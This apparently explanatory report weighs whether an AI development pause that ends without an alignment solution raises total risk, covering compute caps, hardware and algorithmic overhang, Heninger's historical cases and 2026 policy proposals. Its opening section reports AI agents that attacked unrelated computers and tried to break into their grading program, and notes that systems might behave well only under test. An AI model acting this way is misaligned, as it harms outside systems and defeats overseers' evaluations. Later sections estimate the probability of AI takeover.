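# Whether a pause in AI development that ends without an alignment solution leaves the world worse off

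## What a pause is, how it can end, and what "worse off" means

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to improving the most capable AI systems, by one company, one country or many countries together. People who propose a pause usually want time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people checking them. A pause may end without a method that makes further development safe, and companies may then go back to building more powerful systems. Since 2023, people who agree that AI is dangerous have disagreed about whether such a "delay-only pause" would leave the world in more danger than no pause.

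Alignment is hard partly because developers train an AI system rather than write its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, then test the result. A system can pass the tests and still act on aims nobody wanted, and a capable enough system might recognise a test and behave well only there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, describes a recent case at its rival OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic harm.

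Frontier AI means the most capable current systems, which a handful of companies build. An AI system has now solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Unreleased Anthropic models have found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though it would need an impractical amount of computing power, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). AI also speeds up its own development. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

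Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems, or the amount of calculation involved. Frontier systems need a great deal of compute, and the chips come from a narrow supply chain, so governments can count and restrict them. A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on how much compute a training run or a developer may use.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a developer who doubles its chips and halves the calculation needed for a given result has four times the effective compute. If this happens while a pause forbids anyone to train a stronger system, the best AI is no better than before, but developers have the means to build a much better one. An overhang is the gap between the capabilities reached under a pause and those that existing hardware and algorithms would allow if the pause ended.

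### From the 2023 letter to the calls of late 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and thousands of people signed it. Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Pause For Thought*, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter.

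Critics of a six-month pause raised objections that have shaped the debate ever since. They said that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run even without a pause. They also said that chips would keep improving, so progress would come in one jump when the pause ended instead of gradually, and that the companies most likely to obey were the ones that cared most about safety. Some participants in the debate wanted to save the pause for just before AI became dangerous, some wanted it to last until a regulator was in place, and a few wanted to stop for decades. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire. Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause might last far longer than its supporters planned and then collapse. David Manheim, who favoured a pause, concluded that the two sides disagreed mostly about predictions, above all how hard alignment would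 be, and much less about values.

The idea returned in 2026 with support from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

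Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his direction within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Among those who did not, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company should make its own technology safe, and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia saw no need for new laws, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, has objected that slowing down lets China catch up and that the rules would suit large companies that can afford to comply.

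*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed its next training run, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and insisted on continuing to build smarter AI. Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws.

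The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants an earlier and longer halt. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that the group thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown such as the group's Plan A. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years.

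The delay-only case matters because Amodei's argument for extra time depends on that time producing better alignment, and Lifland does not expect a year or two to be enough. A country pausing alone may get no more than that. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) writes that halting AI and later resuming "in a worse position" looks like a blunder, but whether the position would be worse is disputed.

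### What a pause stops, and who stops

Pause proposals restrict different things, and whatever a proposal doesn't restrict continues to grow. The narrowest kind caps large training runs. Most participants in the 2023 debate had in mind something like a ban on models trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which governments would enforce by tracking high-performance chips. Developers could still build smaller models, find new uses for old ones and research better algorithms.

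A halt to capability research goes further. The simplest way to impose one, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is to let companies use their compute only to serve customers and make them leave the rest idle. They keep their revenue but cannot train a better model. The group admits that companies could stockpile training data in advance, and that their human staff could still find more efficient ways to run models. Research is also harder to police than hardware. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that as algorithms improve, developers can do more with any compute that escapes the restrictions.

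A halt to chip production keeps the stock of chips from growing, but by itself it doesn't affect the chips that companies already own or the algorithms that run on them.

| Restriction | Stock of chips | Algorithms | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Grows | Improve | Stops above the cap |
| Halt to capability research | Grows | Improve slowly, through leaks | Stops |
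| Halt to chip production | Stops growing | Improve | Continues on existing chips |
| Pacing | Grows | Improve more slowly | Continues more slowly |

Pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping it. (The AI Futures Project also counts a temporary pause as pacing.) One version limits the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. Amodei's waiting period is another version. Lifland's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In the same model, a six-week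 hold on one training run causes only two or three days of delay if other research continues. The estimates are very uncertain, but they show that the delay a stoppage causes can differ greatly from the length of the stoppage.

It also matters who stops. A single company can pause without anyone's permission, but Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A government can bind all the companies in its territory, and its options for pausing then depend on its lead and its rival's catch-up time. The lead is how many months a developer or country is ahead of its closest rival. The catch-up time is how long the rival would need to reach the frontier if the leader stood still. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at roughly four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. The catch-up time is longer because Chinese companies learn from American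 models and algorithms, which would stop improving during a US pause. An agreement among the leading countries could allow a pause of years or even decades, but it would take longer to set up and could leave far more unused compute if it collapsed.

### How a pause ends

The simplest way for a pause to end is on a fixed date, as the 2023 letter proposed. Companies know the date in advance, so they can order chips, collect data and plan training runs for the day after. The pause ends on that date whether or not researchers have learned anything.

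A pause can collapse at an unplanned time if one party breaks the terms, or if training becomes so cheap that no government can monitor all the hardware capable of it. Barnett feared that an indefinite pause would need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it, and would otherwise collapse and leave an overhang. A collapse would probably also end the inspections and limits that came with the pause, when they are most needed.

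Governments may also decide to resume development despite the risk, most plausibly because a rival outside the pause is catching up. Under Lifland's plan, if talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. The authority that ordered the pause would survive and could attach conditions. Development could also resume less visibly under what Westover (2026) calls safety-case-based pacing, which requires a company to halt whenever outside auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also written for the AI Futures Project, Westover says that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument of that kind for a dangerously capable model, and expects commercial pressure to produce approvals anyway. The pause would then count officially as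 a success even though the problem was unsolved.

In a gradual lifting, the authorities raise the limit in steps and test the new systems at each step. The limits Altman proposes would also rise as confidence in safety measures grows. A gradual lifting can spread an overhang over months or years, as long as every developer able to jump ahead keeps to the steps, which is harder when they have a close rival.

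### Worse off than what?

Resumption is the period after a pause ends, when developers again improve frontier systems. To judge fairly whether the pause left the world worse off, we should compare it with the same world without a pause, with the same companies and governments and an equally difficult alignment problem, and follow both to the end of the dangerous period. Comparing the world at resumption with the world before the pause is not enough. Better chips and closer rivals may make the world look more dangerous at resumption, but without a pause it might already have far more capable AI by that date.

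"Worse off" here mainly means a higher total probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, whether it comes from AI that escapes control, people who misuse AI or a war over it. The date matters less. If a pause moves a 40 per cent risk from 2028 to 2030, the total is still 40 per cent, so the world is no safer or more dangerous by this measure. The two extra years still matter a good deal to the people who live through them, and the delay harms anyone whom an earlier AI-discovered cure would have saved.

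The total risk from AI combines state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the risk per month of having AI of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a more capable AI whose properties are not yet known. A delay-only pause adds months of state hazard at the current level and postpones the next step. It changes the total risk much only if it makes the steps larger or smaller, or changes who takes them and how well prepared they are. The steps that worry forecasters most fall in the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover, compared with about 40 per cent under a well-run system of risk limits. A delay-only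 pause would not necessarily reduce the risk as much, because the lower figure depends on regulators holding companies to safer methods throughout.

The total should also include dangers unrelated to AI, if AI would have helped to remove them. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance of ruin or steep decline within a century without AI at over 50 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, the second figure comes to about 0.7 per cent a year, though the blog's forecast puts most of that danger generations away. This danger hardly matters for a pause of a year or two, but it might if the pause lasted several decades.

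Judging a pause after it has failed is different from judging it beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment is equally likely to be manageable or very hard. If it is manageable, a solution is found during a pause, and the risk falls from 30 per cent to 10. If it is very hard, the pause fails and the risk rises from 50 per cent to 55. Beforehand, pausing is worth doing because it lowers the average risk from 40 per cent to 32.5. If alignment then turns out to be very hard, the pause has added five points of risk. A critic who compared the 55 per cent with the 40 expected beforehand would blame the pause for fifteen points, but ten of those come from learning that alignment is very hard.

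With these numbers, a pause is worth trying if its chance of success is above one in five. Evidence that failed pauses do harm raises the chance of success a pause needs, but isn't enough to rule out pausing. If failed pauses do no harm, a pause with even a small chance of success lowers the total risk, and the case against it has to rest on the other drawbacks of delay.

The effects that could push the total up or down are these:

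- Companies may go on buying chips and building data centres, and so resume with far more compute than anyone has used before.
- Researchers may keep improving algorithms under a compute cap, which raises effective compute without a single new chip.
- Capabilities may rise faster on resumption than they would have without a pause, leaving less time to find faults in one system before the next arrives.
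- Careful developers and countries may lose their lead to those that kept going, and with it the ability to slow down later, when AI is more dangerous.
- An agreement that breaks down may leave governments more hostile to one another, while one that holds for a time may teach them how to verify the next.
- Voters and officials may dismiss later warnings after a pause with nothing to show for it, or may find a second pause easier because there has been a first.
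- The extra time may leave behind things that fall short of a solution but still reduce risk, such as better protection against the theft of models, trained auditors and partial safety methods.

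## Chips and data centres that accumulate during a pause

Suppose governments cap training runs at the size of the largest one so far. AI companies can't train a bigger model, but they can still sell access to their existing models, and they need chips to run them. Chip designers release faster chips, and companies install them in new data centres. Most of these machines can also train models. When governments lift the cap two years later, a company can start a run many times larger than any before it, without having trained models of the sizes in between. Hardware overhang is the part of an overhang that comes from this build-up of chips and data centres.

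The compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster than the stock of chips. It has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of those were running by the end of the year, since chips take time to install. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

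Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips, partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's data. The leading developers have also added compute faster than everyone else, and OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025. But runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, and developers are likely to reach that limit around 2027. A few companies also can't take a growing share of the world's chips indefinitely. So growth in training compute might slow within a few years even without a pause.

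At recent growth rates, the largest training run would be 25 times bigger after two years without a pause, while the world's installed compute would be about seven times bigger. Developers would have to make up the difference by training for longer and using a larger share of the chips. A developer could do the same after a two-year pause, but longer training would delay its model, and taking machines away from customers would reduce its revenue.

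### Catching up or starting again

Whether this hardware leads to a jump depends on how progress resumes. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple models. In what it calls the catch-up model, the achievable level of AI keeps rising during a pause, and developers reach it quickly once they are free to. In the other, which we can call the restart model, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause makes everything two years late. With fivefold annual growth, the catch-up model allows a training run 25 times the old record soon after a two-year pause ends, while in the restart model developers need two more years to get there. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two, but doesn't know where.

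We can distinguish the models by asking how good GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of its size in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, developers mainly lacked compute, and extra chips should let them catch up. If it would have been far worse, developers also needed several years of better algorithms, data and practice, only some of which could improve during a pause.

AI Impacts also asks whether a leading developer could quickly carry out a training run of 10^28 arithmetic operations without wasting most of them. The chips for such a run exist as of late 2026. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, it could perform roughly 10^28 operations in three months. It remains uncertain whether a developer that had never trained on that scale would know how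 to use that much computation well.

Research budgets suggest that developers need much more than a large final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the runs that produced released models took about 10 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12 and 23 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on work such as experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. If developers lacked only compute, they would presumably put more of it into the final run. This evidence favours the restart model, though less strongly if the cap permits small experiments, because developers could then do much of the groundwork during the pause.

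The speed with which rivals close in on the leader is weak support for the catch-up model, because after a worldwide pause nobody would be ahead to learn from. It is also unclear how much computation rivals save by copying. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and therefore use a larger share of its computation on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

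AI Impacts gives another reason to doubt that developers would fully catch up after a pause. Each new model brings in revenue, investors, staff and data, and can help with research on its successor. A developer that stops releasing better models loses some of these benefits. It also loses practice, since a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had completed one of 10^27 the year before.

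The two models also differ in how much a developer loses by pausing alone. Suppose it is six months ahead and pauses for four months. In the catch-up model, it soon returns to where it would have been without the pause and regains its six-month lead. In the restart model, its lead falls to two months and stays there. The leader therefore loses less in the model with the larger overhang. Critics who expect a pause to cause both a sharp jump and a lasting loss of lead need to explain why the leader could not make that jump too. They might answer that the leader lost staff and customers during the pause, but that would also reduce the overhang it can use.

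### Whether companies would keep buying chips

A large hardware overhang requires companies to keep buying chips that they can't use for their next model, and a pause might stop those purchases. Much of the value of AI companies depends on what investors expect from future systems. If governments ban those systems, investors may put their money elsewhere, and chip designers may cut research and cancel plans for new factories. Fewer engineers may enter the field. Rebuilding investment, chip development and the workforce could then take years.

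The reply is that companies also need chips to run existing models, and the 2026 figures support it considerably. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still take about a tenth of the research half, they use about 5 per cent of the company's compute, and a cap would forbid only the largest of them. The five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. A training cap would therefore directly reduce demand for chips by very little.

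A halt to all capability research would remove more demand. It would affect about half of OpenAI's compute and probably more than half of Anthropic's, since Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models. But customers could use much of that capacity if the rules allowed it. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If both rates continued and a company doubled its serving capacity by closing its research, customers would use up the extra capacity in seven to nine months.

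However, demand might not keep growing that fast if models stopped improving. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because customers wanted its models for coding and other long tasks. Better models made much of that demand possible. Many businesses have yet to adopt existing models, so demand would probably keep rising for a while after a freeze, but nobody knows for how long.

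Chipmakers had plenty of customers in 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year total between $720 billion and $740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries from suppliers. Chip production also has physical limits. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes a severe shortage of the fast memory they require. Manufacturers with a backlog of orders can lose some customers without making fewer chips.

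Construction times also suggest that data centre capacity would keep growing during a short pause. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites due to open in the first two years of a pause would already be under construction when it began. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Meta would more likely finish the site and use it for its existing products than abandon it halfway.

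A lack of finance could slow this build-up during a pause. Epoch AI notes that AI investment now consumes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, and that its rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue after 2026. Companies spend this much because they expect AI to earn far more later. A pause that looked likely to last could weaken that expectation long before customer demand fell, even if it did not end AI investment permanently.

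A rough calculation of how much this matters assumes that installed compute triples in the year before a two-year pause, as it did in 2025, that chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, as it has since 2023, and that no chips wear out.

| Spending on chips during the pause | Installed compute after two years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Grows as before, so that sales of computing power rise 2.5-fold a year | 6.8 |
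| Stays flat | 3.5 |
| Falls by half | 2.2 |
| Falls by half, and chips stop improving | 1.7 |

Lower spending would greatly shrink the overhang but not remove it. If spending stayed flat, the world would have about half as much compute when the pause ended as it would have had without one. The jump would be smaller, and developers would need time to make up the missing hardware.

The argument about lost investment is much stronger for a ten-year pause. Chips bought in the early years would be nearly useless for frontier training by the end. Epoch AI finds that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears about four years after the chip's release. The overhang would then depend on what designers had invented and factories had built during the pause, and both would reflect many years of lower expectations.

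### What limits a sudden jump

A developer can't use all the world's AI chips for one training run, because they belong to different companies and are spread across many sites. If sales continued to grow at the recent rate, the Colossus 2 data centre would hold only about 3 per cent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2026. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but companies that only served existing models to customers during a pause would have less reason to build such large sites, since smaller ones would be enough. A developer would then have to build a giant cluster after the pause or train across several sites at once.

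A large computing cluster can be built quickly if the land, power and chips are ready. Colossus 2 had no working capacity in early September 2025, but by mid-October it had the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, and by April 2026 it had twice that. Building on an undeveloped site takes far longer, but a company that knew when the pause would end could have the cluster ready by then.

To complete an enormous training run quickly, a company would also have to move machines away from paying customers. Anthropic already schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Research compute alone wouldn't be enough. If a company's final runs take a tenth of its research compute over a year, putting all its research compute into a single run for three months gives that run only two and a half times the compute that final runs normally use in a year.

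Engineering would also delay much larger training runs after a pause. A run several times larger than any before it can fail in ways that smaller runs did not reveal, so developers normally test their methods at increasing sizes first. A company that skipped these tests would risk wasting months on a bad model. AI agents can now do much of the programming and fault-finding, which may shorten this stage, but the run itself still takes months. If preparation and testing take three months and the run takes another three, the first much larger model would appear half a year after the cap ends. A large hardware overhang would therefore most plausibly compress several years of growth in training compute into perhaps one or two.

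But some of the extra hardware matters even if nobody uses it for a giant training run. A commenter on the AI Impacts post estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but can probably run on about eight. The number of copies of a trained model that can work at the same time depends on how many chips are available. If a pause delays a dangerous model by two years while the stock of chips grows sevenfold, up to seven times as many copies can run when it arrives. This also happens in the restart model, because running more copies requires only that the chips exist. The same chips could also run AI systems that look for faults or defend computer networks.

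### Heninger's search for overhang in other technologies

Late in 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for signs of overhang in the history of other technologies. He wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a law, stopped a clear trend of progress while an important input kept improving, as chips might during an AI pause. If there was an overhang, the better input would make the technology improve unusually fast once the obstacle disappeared, until it returned to its old trend. Heninger examined several hundred graphs from two collections of historical data and separately considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

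The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers set no new records between 1939 and 1947 and made little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. Progress then stopped again, just short of the old trend.

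The pause in optical cable progress was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three separate advances at once, though on a graph the pause and rapid return to trend look even more like an overhang. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. The United States, by contrast, did ban alcohol, and ended Prohibition after 13 years. Heninger could not find good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

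A reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example of overhang. The treaties restricted battleships while aircraft went on improving, and the United States then built warships very quickly during the Second World War. Heninger found a possible overhang in the tonnage of the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. He later concluded that the data were too unreliable to use. The war would also have led to much shipbuilding without the treaties.

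He concluded that AI progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than at a much faster one. He suggested that governments rarely lift a restriction completely, that investors and talented people leave a field whose future looks doubtful, and that the pause itself reduces demand for the input. Research on recombinant DNA shows how restrictions last. After a temporary halt in 1974, scientists resumed most experiments under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

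Heninger's evidence is more about how pauses end than about what happens after a sudden end. Very few of his cases combined a pause imposed from outside, a complete reversal of it, and an input that kept improving in the meantime. In the clearest case with all three, progress was extremely fast for a time. Full reversals are rare, but that is less reassuring for a delay-only pause, because it ends with development starting again. Any limits that remained would still reduce the jump in progress.

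Racing cars are also a poor guide to how quickly AI development would resume. Few people had the money or the motive to build a faster car, and the first jet-powered record came five years after jet engines were first widely sold. AI companies would have strong reasons to use their chips on the first day after a pause. But a pause could also slow the development of chips, because AI companies buy nearly all AI chips, while racing cars were too small a part of the market for a pause in record attempts to slow the development of jet engines. Heninger's point about falling demand is therefore serious for a long pause. For a pause of a year or two, the chip orders and data centre construction of 2026 are better evidence than any of his cases, and they suggest that the stock of chips would continue to grow.

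## Algorithmic progress under a compute cap

Under a compute cap, a developer can still use better algorithms or training data to reach a higher capability with the same compute, or the same capability with less. OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, this improvement implies that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. Developers could therefore still build a stronger system every year if governments froze training runs at their present size.

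Estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.6-fold to sixtyfold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put it at 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds 1.6-fold when the training data and model size stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates sixtyfold by measuring how little compute later models needed to match an earlier model's capability.

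Catching up is easier than advancing, partly because a developer can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and used 3 per cent of the compute. A developer already at the cap can't do this, because nobody has a stronger model to copy. The high estimates of algorithmic progress are therefore more useful for judging how many people could soon build a system like today's best than for judging how good the best capped system could become.

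Suppose such a system takes 100,000 chips to train today. At a constant rate of improvement, the same job would later need this many:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips after two years | Chips after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 39,000 | 9,500 |
| 3.5-fold | 8,200 | 190 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 1 |
| 60-fold | 28 | Less than 1 |

Nobody knows whether any of these rates would last five years, but even the middle ones would undermine a fixed cap. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) argues that governments would have to keep lowering the cap and monitoring ever smaller clusters of chips. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, controlling compute would probably stop working. He thinks governments would also have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

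Models are also getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year and attributed about a threefold annual drop to better algorithms. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers explain the rest. Under a cap on training, users could still run more copies of a model each year for the same money, or let one copy work longer on a hard problem.

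### How much research fits under a cap

A compute cap would lose its effect more slowly if researchers needed large experiments to find better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had published unusually detailed accounts of their methods. For each technique, he totaled the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

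Many of the experiments were small. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no calculation, mostly because they were faster ways of getting a mathematically identical result. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

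Barnett then counted how many techniques researchers could have developed under various caps. If each developer had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, they could still have developed about half. A limit of eight H100s gives the same result. Both limits cover everything a research team does, so they are far stricter than a cap on the largest training runs. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

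However, the compute used in these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If the trends continue, developing a typical new technique in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research, though it would still be only a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work of checking that a technique still works in a large model, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully, so they might have developed some of the techniques that the figures place above a given cap. A more serious problem is that the figures count every technique equally, although a few may have mattered far more than the rest.

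*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), led by Gundlach, attributes 88 per cent of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The 88 per cent figure is uncertain because it relies on extending results from small experiments to runs at least 100,000 times larger. If it is even roughly right, developers gained most of their efficiency by using a few ideas at ever larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

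### What happens if experiments stop growing

Whitfill and colleagues examine how slower growth in compute would slow AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and are tidier than most real work.

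Their model has two parts. In the first, time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, algorithms improve according to a formula that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, so does algorithmic efficiency. If all research compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

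To check the first part, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in a family share the same algorithms. A single relationship fitted both families well, with each doubling of training compute lengthening the time horizon by about 37 per cent. They do not regard two families as decisive evidence, and they did not test the second part, which mainly determines the effect of a cap.

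In one illustration based on OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028, which delays a time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033. If the AI must succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years.

The forecast's dates are now outdated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the trend behind the forecast. Public models have reached 27 hours, and at this pace they would reach a month of work within about ten months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while plausible errors in the estimates of how long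 tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The forecast is still useful for estimating how long a slowdown in compute growth might delay progress, but not for predicting when AI will reach a given level.

The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they measure different things. Barnett asks whether a successful experiment would have fitted under a cap. Whitfill and colleagues' E includes failed experiments as well as successful ones, and researchers may try hundreds of ideas for each one that works. Eight chips might be enough to test the transformer, but a field in which everybody had only eight chips would test far fewer ideas a year. Past data can't settle how much this matters, because compute, staff and algorithms grew together.

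For a cap on large training runs, the studies are closer than they look. Such a cap leaves experiments alone, and final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, if training compute stops growing and experimental compute does not, time horizons still grow at about half the old rate, all of it through better algorithms. (This uses an estimate they cite of 0.95 for λ/β.)

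If experimental compute stops growing too, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. With β equal to 1, efficiency rises by a constant amount each year. Starting from a rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about 3.5 times its starting level after two years, compared with 12 times if the old rate continued. After ten years it would reach 13.5 times, compared with more than 250,000 times. A government that wants to stop algorithmic progress from eroding a cap therefore has to limit research compute, and the benefit of doing so is much larger in a long pause.

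### AI systems that do research

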